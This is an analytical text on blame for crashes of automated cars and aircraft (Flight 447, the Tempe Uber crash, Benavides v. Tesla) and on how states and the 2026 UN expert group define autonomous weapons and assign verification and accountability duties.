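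One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who were used to automated flight, misunderstood the situation and made it worse. American news reports focused on the pilots' errors, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. She traces part of the trouble to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so a failed handover looks by definition like the pilot's failure. The same reasoning could apply to a Level 3 car that gives its warning on time.

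On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. A safety driver was at the wheel. According to Elish, the software did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

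In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The next year they charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so no civil court decided how to divide the fault.

Even so, the Tempe crash fits Elish's account only in part. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone and that her inattention was the probable cause. She could have braked if she had been watching, so she had more control than the pilots of Flight 447, and it was reasonable to blame her. But the board also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its poor supervision of drivers and its lack of precautions against the boredom of watching a machine that usually works. The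 case supports Elish because nobody at Uber faced a criminal charge for the arrangement that made a lapse so dangerous.

The level of automation did not show who should be held responsible for the Uber crash. Uber was developing software to replace the driver, and under SAE International's rules a prototype is classified at the level its makers intend. If they intended Level 4, the rules would have classified the person at the wheel as a passenger, although her actual job was the same as a Level 2 driver's.

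*Benavides v. Tesla* had a different result. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

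McGee was using a Level 2 system and had stopped watching the road, and Tesla argued that the crash was his fault. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* quotes the company's complaint that the plaintiffs were blaming the car when the driver had "admitted and accepted responsibility". The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. SAE International expects Level 3 and 4 features to enforce the limits of their operational design domain, but does not expect this of Level 2. The jury could therefore find that Tesla had done too little even though its product matched SAE's description of Level 2.

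In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported awards of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two awards are Tesla's share of about $129 million in total losses. Tesla alone must pay the punitive damages, so it owes more than the jury's estimate of the entire loss.

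Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That argument is not strong by itself, because a company can cause the smaller part of a crash and still deserve punishment for its part. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would matter more if the court accepted it. The US Chamber of Commerce and its allies object that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the judgment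 reversed or a new trial. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they asked, as an alternative, for punitive damages to be limited to three times the compensatory award. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory award. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

If the verdict stands, McGee, the nearest human, bears two-thirds of the blame rather than all of it. Legal procedure probably explains some of the contrast with Tempe. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage and make a company pay its share, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, and a distracted driver is much easier to prosecute than a company with many employees. Time may also have mattered, since the jury in *Benavides* gave its verdict more than six years after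 the crash. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a widely reported accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press reported those accidents, months of inquiries had already identified the manufacturer's software as a cause.

One could reply to Elish that blame falls on the wrong person only when nobody has settled in advance who is responsible for what. The British Act best supports this reply. If a car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge has statutory protection from prosecution, and the authorised self-driving entity cannot shift the blame to that person. German law gives Level 3 drivers some of the same protection by letting them look away from the road. Both laws address the situation of drivers who would otherwise be blamed for not watching a car they had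 good reason to trust.

Giving drivers a clear role does not prevent crashes if people perform that role badly. The Tempe driver's job was clearly to watch the road and brake if the software failed, and McGee's role was also clear. In both cases the clarity made it easier to establish who had failed, but it did not make the failure less likely. Lawmakers who assign roles also have to check whether an ordinary person can fill them, for instance by testing how long people take to regain their grasp of the traffic after reading and setting the warning time accordingly. The law also has to cover the cars that people buy. Now that Mercedes-Benz and BMW are dropping Level 3, a German driver who wants help on the motorway will mostly find Level 2 systems, and will have to watch the road and answer for what the system does.

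## How states define autonomous weapons

When diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, they had no common scale like the SAE International levels used in traffic law, and governments brought their own definitions. UN negotiators did not settle on a shared working text until September 2026. The national definitions still matter because they help determine which weapons a country's officials must examine before buying them and which weapons a promise of restraint covers.

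### Four definitions

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this definition is based on the operator's role, not the sophistication of the technology. The wording has hardly changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 version drops the word "human" before "operator", but that version also defines an operator as a person, so the effect is small.

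The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find candidates, rank the chosen targets, time the shot and steer the missile. A group has to be a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank. If an officer sends an armed drone against six tanks at a crossroads, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if it does all the flying and aiming. If she sends it to destroy any tank of that model in the valley, it is autonomous. In the first case, an investigator can ask her why she chose those six tanks. In the second, she chose only a description, so the investigator also has to find out how well the drone applied it.

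The two categories may overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets but semi-autonomous if its makers *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected, so a drone with an automatic targeting mode that nobody plans to use could meet both definitions. California's rules for cars raise a similar problem with capability and intent.

The directive also has an "operator-supervised" category for weapons that a person can watch and stop. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes these from autonomous weapons, but the directive's glossary counts them as autonomous. None of the categories is forbidden to the US military, and the legal publication Lawfare calls the belief that the directive bans certain weapons a widespread misperception. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the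 armed forces field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a similar definition in 2016, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce. It covers any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes any use of force against it. The definition has no semi-autonomous category or list of exclusions.

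British military doctrine of 2017 set a much higher bar for autonomy. A machine had to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action without depending on human oversight. Air University, the US Air Force's academic institution, traces the same language to 2011 and interprets it as requiring something close to general artificial intelligence. Britain later adopted NATO's broader definition of an autonomous system but kept its own. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British forces now work to a standard of "appropriate human oversight", set out in a policy document of November 2024. That standard sets duties for people and does not require anyone to decide whether a machine understands its orders.

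China's 2018 position paper lists five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. The weapon carries a lethal payload, performs its whole task without human intervention or control, and cannot be stopped once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets. It also learns from its environment and can develop beyond what people expected. A weapon must have all five characteristics to qualify, so one with an off switch is excluded. The paper is a negotiating position, and the Chinese armed forces had used a very different definition in 2011.

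### A mine, a ship's gun and a missile

Particular weapons make the differences easier to see. An anti-vehicle mine explodes when its sensor registers a heavy vehicle. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun detects an incoming missile and fires at it while a sailor watches and can stop the gun. A pilot chooses the target for a fire-and-forget missile, which steers itself there after launch.

| Weapon | US directive (2023) | ICRC (2016) | Britain (2017) | China (2018) |
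|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Excluded by name | Arguably autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous: it does not learn |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous: the crew can stop it, and it does not learn |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous if a person chose the target | Not autonomous | Not autonomous: a person chose the target, and it does not learn |

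Under the ICRC's definition, a landmine's status depends on whether a sensor that reacts to weight or metal is "selecting" anything. Taddeo and Blanchard would say it is not, because they treat a landmine as merely automatic. The American wording raises the same problem, but the directive avoids it by excluding mines. A landmine has four of the five characteristics in China's definition: it can kill, it needs no human control, there is often no way to stop it, and it cannot tell an army lorry from a bus. It falls outside the definition only because it does not learn. The Phalanx, though much more sophisticated, has fewer of the five characteristics.

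A missile can change category under the directive without any change to its parts. Some missiles switch on their seekers only in flight and home in on what they find. The directive counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the likelihood that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view. If the crew fires the same missile into a crowded strait, the missile may select the target itself. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects more broadly that many existing weapons fit more than one of the American categories depending on their mode, and gives the example of the C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. An inspector who examined only the hardware could not classify such a weapon, and an inquiry into a mistaken strike would need records of the mode and the tactics the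 crew used.

None of the three weapons is autonomous under the British or Chinese definition, so a ban that used either one would not require any state to give them up. A ban on everything the ICRC's definition covers would require navies to give up a gun from the 1970s that protects sailors from missiles that may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

The United States combines a broad definition with exemptions. Senior officials do not have to review a supervised weapon that protects a crewed ship or an occupied base from sudden or massive attack, as long as it does not target people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required senior review of any weapon. For at least six years, then, no weapon had needed the review, even though weapons already in service met the definition.

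### Twelve definitions compared

Taddeo and Blanchard compared 12 definitions, dating mostly from 2012 to 2020, from ten states, the ICRC and NATO. Governments had endorsed some of these definitions, and others came from official documents. The four characteristics that recurred most often were autonomy, the capacity to adapt, human intervention and control, and the purpose of the weapon.

States' definitions of autonomous weapons differ on autonomy, human control, learning and purpose. Germany's covers only weapons that completely exclude people from decisions about their use, while Switzerland's covers weapons that even partly replace a person in tasks that international humanitarian law governs. The Dutch definition applies when people launch an attack knowing that they cannot stop it, so it excludes a Phalanx with a sailor at the controls. Only the French and Chinese definitions mention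 learning. They also refer specifically to lethal force, whereas the Canadian, German, Israeli and British definitions state no purpose.

Taddeo and Blanchard object that none of the 12 definitions specifies which steps of an attack the machine performs. They cite the political scientist Heather Roff, who complained in 2014 that it was unclear whether "select" in the American definition included detecting the target. If it does not, a person presumably detects the target, and some of the hardest ethical questions go unexamined. The current directive is clearer, defining target selection as identifying a target or group "for engagement", but it does not settle whether a machine that only picks out objects for a person to consider has begun to select.

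The comparison is useful mainly for showing where the definitions disagree, because the 12 texts are of very different kinds. Canada's is a working definition from its defence department and has no official status. NATO's describes autonomous systems in general. Israel's statement contains hardly any test and consists mostly of the claim that people, never machines, make the decisions. Fewer than 12 of the texts therefore give a test that anyone could apply to a weapon.

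Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition starts from their test of autonomy, which is whether a machine can change its internal state unaided. An autonomous weapon must also be meant to exert physical force and be able to "identify, select or attack" its target without intervention. The definition applies whether or not the machine can learn or is under human control. It has the advantage of covering existing weapons.

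The main weakness of Taddeo and Blanchard's definition is the word "or". A fire-and-forget missile attacks without intervention once the pilot has launched it, so it appears to qualify even though the pilot chose the target. They criticise other definitions for neglecting learning, but learning is optional in their own and so does not affect which weapons qualify. Their claim that the definition is value-neutral is hard to accept, because replacing "and" with "or" greatly increases the number of weapons a rule could cover, and no fact about the machines shows which word is correct.

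### The charge of self-interest

In 2017 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research predicted that supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons would each seek a definition that served their interests. There is good evidence that governments did. Britain promised not to acquire autonomous weapons, but defined them as a kind of weapon that nobody was building. France described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems with no link to the military chain of command, which few commanders would want. Taddeo and Blanchard report that China supported a ban on using autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover less autonomous ones. The Chinese armed forces' 2011 definition was broader. It covered any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, which would include many systems now in development.

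Defenders of narrow definitions can reply that states will not sign a treaty that outlaws the guns protecting their own crews, and that a treaty without the main military powers would achieve little. Norway's definition follows this approach by excluding highly automatic weapons already in use if they operate within tight limits of space and time. This protects existing arsenals, but an inspector can check the limits by looking at a weapon's range and how long it stays switched on.

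The argument that a narrow definition makes a rule workable is much weaker for the British and Chinese definitions. No inspector can measure whether a machine understands a commander's intent, and a government could always deny that its own machine does. China's criterion, that nobody can stop the weapon, is easier to check but very easy to avoid meeting. A narrow definition can make a rule workable only if it covers a weapon that an army might want.

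The breadth of these definitions seems to depend on the commitments attached to them, though motives are difficult to prove. China's narrow definition accompanied its support for a ban, and Britain's accompanied a promise not to acquire such weapons. The American definition is much broader, but its main consequence is an internal review with generous exemptions. The ICRC, which has no weapons to protect, chose the broadest wording of the four. A negotiator who wants a state to accept a broader definition may therefore have more success by offering a milder duty than by arguing about the meaning of autonomy.

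### The American definition under revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave early September as the deadline, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 definitions are the latest available. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. A narrower definition could shorten those reports even if the weapons stayed the same.

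The main proposal for a broader definition concerns software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, when the software directing it increasingly chooses the target. A program might combine video from a hundred drones, pick a target and assign the nearest armed drone to hit it. Because the program itself carries no explosive, officials could decide that it is not a weapon system and so falls outside the directive. CSIS would extend the definition to any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

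That change would close a gap, but CSIS also suggests that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". That wording could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. CSIS also uses the term "autonomous" loosely. It says that no army has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, but later says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

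Bill S. 4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would write the directive's categories into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it three days after the president's memorandum, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill copies much of the directive's glossary but, like Taddeo and Blanchard, uses "or" in defining an autonomous weapon as one that could "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Taken literally, this definition includes fire-and-forget missiles, because they engage targets by themselves. The bill also classifies weapons that identify and track targets by themselves as semi-autonomous, so many weapons would belong to both categories.

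This overlap matters because the bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they cannot function autonomously, whereas the directive's exemption depends on whether anyone intends them to. If a missile's ability to engage a target by itself counts as functioning autonomously, the bill's exemption would cover hardly any modern weapon. The committee could avoid this by restoring the word "and".

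The bill's rule on accountability depends less on these distinctions. For any weapon in either category that uses AI to propose or engage targets, the secretary of defense would have to identify a commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets and what its operators did. An unmanned weapon that lost contact with its operator would not be allowed to choose new targets. That last requirement would be a serious limitation for the armed forces, since the Congressional Research Service describes operations with poor or no communications as the expected use of autonomous weapons.

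O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

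### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The directive's definitions also became part of a dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept any restrictions. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that the AI companies consider these weapons not ready yet, and Anthropic did not object to them in principle. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the dispute as a reason to update the definitions.

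The directive has no "fully autonomous" category. The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with people out of the loop. Under that definition, a clause barring Claude from fully autonomous weapons would still let it help run a ship's gun as long as a sailor could stop it. A clause that used the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon would rule this out. Neither wording would clearly prevent Claude from recommending targets for a person to approve, as the Pentagon's Maven software does.

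A developer would also struggle to check whether the armed forces were following such a clause. Transformer cites a source who told The Verge that OpenAI's classifiers, programs that screen how people use its models, could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a target before a strike. The American definition depends on that kind of human act, which the developer cannot see. To enforce the clause, a developer would need access to military records or would have to rely on the Pentagon's word.

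The presidential memorandum of June requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit the government's use of their products. The memorandum's text is somewhat narrower. It refers to a repeated pattern of conduct, so it might not cover a company that asked for one restriction and then dropped the request.

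The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), but the ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On that reasoning, the company's power over Claude counts against it whichever definition of an autonomous weapon the company has in mind.

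## The working definition agreed at the UN in September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty under which 128 states restrict weapons, such as booby-traps, that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which decides by consensus, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting the elements of a possible agreement but did not settle whether it would be binding.

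The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes such a weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Subparagraph A deals with weapons whose targets people have partly or wholly set in advance. Subparagraph B deals with lethal weapons whose use kills no one, and subparagraph C allows states to revise the description later.

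The states call this a "working characterization" rather than a definition. Pakistan stressed during the talks that it only identifies which weapons later rules would cover and does not ban or permit anything. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the arguments over its wording in transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. The UN does not treat these transcripts as official records, and they contain mistakes such as "little force" for "lethal force", so they are better evidence of which side a state took than of anyone's exact words.

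### Identifying, selecting and engaging

The group changed its mind several times about what a machine must do alone to count as autonomous. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) traces the changes up to the summer of 2026. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, also wrote the EJIL: Talk! post.

| Text | What the machine does without a person |
|---|---|
| 2019 report | Identifies, selects or engages a target |
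| August 2024 draft | Identifies, selects and engages, or supports these tasks |
| November 2024 draft | Engages, and also identifies or selects (or both) |
| May 2025 draft | Selects and engages |
| December 2025 draft | Identifies, selects and engages |
| September 2026 report | Identifies, selects and engages |

The "or" in the 2019 wording could include fire-and-forget missiles, as it does in Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, while "and" excludes them. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dropped "identify" in May 2025, arguing that selecting a target includes identifying it. Some states replied that these are separate phases of an attack and that the shorter wording might cover ordinary weapons, so he restored the word in December. Norway said it had made a big concession by accepting "identify" as an additional requirement.

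Each additional verb is another condition a weapon can fail to meet, and so fall outside the description. For example, software might find a column of vehicles and propose them one by one, while an officer presses "approve" every few seconds without looking. If approving a target counts as selecting it, the weapon is not autonomous, however little the officer knows about the targets. Sari accepts that this worry is valid but does not think using "or" would solve the problem. He would return to "select and engage", treating identification as part of selection, and then ask which tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the machine. That is a better guide than the number of verbs, but someone would still have to judge whether the officer had really decided to approve each target.

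The word "identify" is unclear. Sari finds at least five meanings in the group's debates, from detecting that an object is present to classifying it legally as a military objective. In 2025 the ICRC proposed a definition under which a machine identifies a target by scanning its surroundings and matching a person or object to a stored profile. The December draft restored the verb without that definition. South Africa later asked for "positively identify", to make the description more demanding. Norway objected that this would exclude weapons too crude to identify their targets reliably, although they would be more worrying than the weapons it covered. The objection is a good one, because reliability should be a duty the rules impose rather than a condition for the rules to apply.

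### What a weapon can do and what it is for

China wanted to limit the description to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of a device for lighting up a battlefield, which might hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances. India and Israel also preferred "designed to", without China's "primarily". According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, the Chair answered that armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose, as they did with an 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun that proved very effective against tanks. Norway added that intentions are hard to prove, and that most weapons are designed to have a physical effect rather than specifically to kill.

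On 4 September, before the group adopted the report, the Chair read out the understandings on which it had worked. According to the United Nations transcript, the description depends on what a system can do, and the group considered but did not adopt tests based on purpose or primary function. The description therefore covers the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. China's wording would probably have excluded the Harpy because it attacks radars. The description also covers a drone with an automatic targeting mode that nobody plans to use. The American directive could place such a drone in two categories at once.

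States had more trouble agreeing on how to describe lethality. Russia asked for the words "causing death to a person", while the United States, India, Israel and South Korea supported "with lethal force". Panama asked whether a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb would then fall outside the description, and Austria objected that "lethal force" is not a common term in international humanitarian law. Brazil suggested "physical force" and Switzerland suggested "force". The Chair said he needed the word "lethal" to get consensus.

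The adopted definition includes the phrase "in a way that results in loss of life". Under the Chair's recorded understanding, the words "is capable of" also govern this phrase, so a weapon needs only the ability to kill. Without that reading, the definition would seem to depend on whether an attack killed anyone, which nobody knows until afterward. A Harpy that destroys an unattended radar still qualifies, since its warhead could have killed a crew. A machine that could only jam a drone's radio or catch it in a net would presumably not qualify. Because almost any explosive weapon can kill, the condition that ended the dispute over lethality excludes few of the weapons states were arguing about.

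The phrase "operating together" may matter more. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts the weapon needs in order to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair said the new phrase means the same thing in simpler language. Sari doubts this, and argues in EJIL: Talk! that almost any sensor in a military network might now count because it could contribute to an attack. States might then have to review such sensors as they review new weapons.

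That reading goes further than the grammar requires, since only the combination as a whole has to be capable of the attack. Sari makes a stronger point when he says that the combination can change from one attack to the next. A camera may find the target in one attack and only confirm it in another, so an inspector could not always list the weapon's parts in advance. The looser phrase does have the advantage of covering software that picks targets for armed drones, which CSIS identified as a gap in the American directive.

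### A specific group of targets

Under the first sentence of subparagraph A, a weapon can qualify as autonomous even though a person has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". People set limits on every weapon that chooses its own targets, so paragraph 25 would cover no weapons if such limits were enough to exclude them. The second sentence of the subparagraph excludes a weapon when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets".

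The ICRC feared that a government might treat "tanks in general" as a specific group. It asked for "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine each tank individually, and Norway, Austria, Switzerland, Bangladesh and others agreed. Russia rejected this word order, and the Chair argued that it would make the word "group" superfluous. Pakistan pointed out that armies usually determine groups by their characteristics, in which case the second sentence could cancel the first. It asked for the record to state that a list of characteristics does not make a specific group.

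Pakistan largely got what it wanted in the understanding that the Chair read out on 4 September, which defines a specific group as one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A system that decides which members of a category to attack still fits the description in paragraph 25. The paragraph therefore covers a drone that an officer sends against any tank in a valley, but not one sent against six particular tanks at a crossroads. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction.

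The ICRC thus got most of the meaning it wanted, though not its wording, but two weaknesses remain. The understanding is not part of the paragraph, so a government that wants a narrower reading can rely on the paragraph alone. The group may also change after the officer has chosen it. If an ambulance joins the six tanks, the weapon may still count as one whose targets people determined, even though nobody selected the ambulance.

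Under the Chair's reading, the description probably covers the Phalanx, the gun that defends ships against missiles. The crew sets a category of fast incoming objects, and the gun determines which of them to shoot. It could also shoot down an aircraft with people on board. Czechia warned against automatically including air and missile defences. Norway saw no harm in including such guns, because they raise no particular concern about human control. Britain could still argue, as it did in 2018, that the Phalanx detects targets without selecting them by its own reasoning.

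Brazil raised a separate problem with timing. An operator may choose one vehicle and send a munition that circles for two days before it strikes, and by then the vehicle may be carrying different people. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also determined the time and circumstances of the attack. The Chair instead proposed the wording "and the moment of engagement". Singapore replied that nobody can fix the exact moment at which a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target, and Türkiye said the addition would classify existing fire-and-forget missiles as autonomous weapons. Britain preferred "circumstances", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack".

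The understandings read out on 4 September do not mention timing. If the exclusion depends on the target alone, Brazil's two-day munition falls outside the definition. A limit on the age of the operator's information would address that weapon more directly than a requirement to know the moment of impact, and would still exclude ordinary missiles.

### Whether people can verify a target before launch

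Existing law contains a duty that depends on who selects the target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that they are attacking military objectives. Sari notes that the duty also exists in customary law, which can bind states that have not joined the protocol. He argues that nobody can complete the verification before activating a weapon that selects its own targets.

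Sari starts with what people have to verify, which the protocol calls "the objectives to be attacked". He takes this to mean the particular people or objects that the weapon will strike. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Military manuals and court judgments support this reading. The American manual requires attackers to confirm that the person or object is the intended target. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, appeal judges refused to infer from the character of the zones that attacks there were lawful.

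An operator who leaves selection to the weapon chooses only a category of target, so at activation nobody knows which object the weapon will strike. Since people cannot verify an object they have not yet identified, Sari concludes that the duty to verify targets continues after activation, until the weapon has found its target. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status and establishing which object it is. People can do some of this in advance, but the weapon has to do the rest. The same difficulty affects the rule against attacks that would cause disproportionate civilian harm, because people have to verify a target before they can weigh that harm against the value of hitting it.

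Sari uses the Harpy to show how the work is divided between people and the weapon. After launch into a chosen area, the Harpy searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a matching source without further approval. Before launch, people can check that the signatures in the library belong to military radars and that the area is suitable, but they cannot check the source of a signal the weapon has not yet received. By contrast, a crew firing an anti-radiation missile at a radar that analysts have already located can finish verifying the target before launch.

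The SPICE-250, an Israeli glide bomb, can recognise targets with a camera and image-recognition software. If a pilot assigns it a launcher that analysts have already found, the software only has to recognise that launcher. If the pilot released it to strike any launcher of a certain type, the software would have to tell a launcher from a lorry, which is the check that concerns Sari. A camera may show more of the surroundings than a radio receiver, including people nearby. But a tanker lorry can look like a launcher, whereas few civilian objects give off the signals of an air-defence radar. How much verification people can safely leave to a weapon therefore depends on its sensor and the type of target, as well as its autonomy.

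According to Sari, the ICRC takes the opposite view of the duty, that the operator must complete verification before launch and may never delegate a legal assessment to a machine. The law imposes duties on people, and a Harpy cannot owe a duty or be held responsible for breaching one. On this view, an operator who cannot yet verify the target should not launch the weapon.

The ICRC's position helps investigators by giving them one person and one moment to examine. But if Sari is right that verification concerns the particular object, the position would rule out almost every weapon that searches for its own targets, except where people knew in advance that anything matching the profile was a lawful target. That might be true of a stretch of sea that civilian ships had left, but not of a town.

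Sari's reading fits the wording of the protocol better, but it leaves the problem of who performs the duty. The duty binds those who plan or decide on the attack, and they may be unable to influence it once a Harpy has been launched. A commander could say that she did everything feasible before launch and that nothing was feasible afterwards, in which case the continuing duty would require nothing of her. For the duty to have any force, "everything feasible" has to include the earlier choice of weapon, area and time limit. A commander who picks a weapon that cannot tell launchers from lorries would then have failed in her duty before launch.

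The two views are compatible in practice for some targets. A commander can judge in advance that any source of a certain radar signal, in a certain area during the next hour, is a lawful target, and the weapon then checks whether a source fits that description. This works for objects that are military by nature, but not for a soldier who surrenders or a farmer's lorry that fighters borrow in the morning and return by noon, because their legal status changes with events. The ICRC's objection is strongest for these targets, since no profile written beforehand can replace the commander's judgement.

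The choice between the two views would also affect an inquiry. If a Harpy hit a civilian radar, investigators who followed the ICRC would focus on the officer who launched it without knowing what it would strike. Those who followed Sari would also have to find out how the weapon matched the signal to its library, which would require the weapon's records and probably the manufacturer's help.

### Responsibility stays with people

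Under the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a March statement by a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the draft's continued recognition of that principle, and Nigeria praised the principle again on 31 August. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the week after the report's adoption, the Chair lists measures on responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements.

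Under the principle, a government cannot answer an inquiry by saying "the system chose the target". The principle does not specify who should answer instead, which could be the commander, the operator or the official who approved the purchase. The practical measures in the December draft are more useful for identifying that person. States would have to place the weapons under a responsible chain of human command and investigate incidents internally. They should also provide controls that operators can understand and train them in the weapon's limits. A trained commander cannot easily plead ignorance, while an untrained one can blame the state for deploying her without training. The draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that states interpret differently.

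### Legal force

States probably found the description easier to accept because it committed them to little. The December draft would have required them to refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, on 3 September the Chair removed a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing and other issues. Some states would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and the Chair thought "should" might weaken duties they already had.

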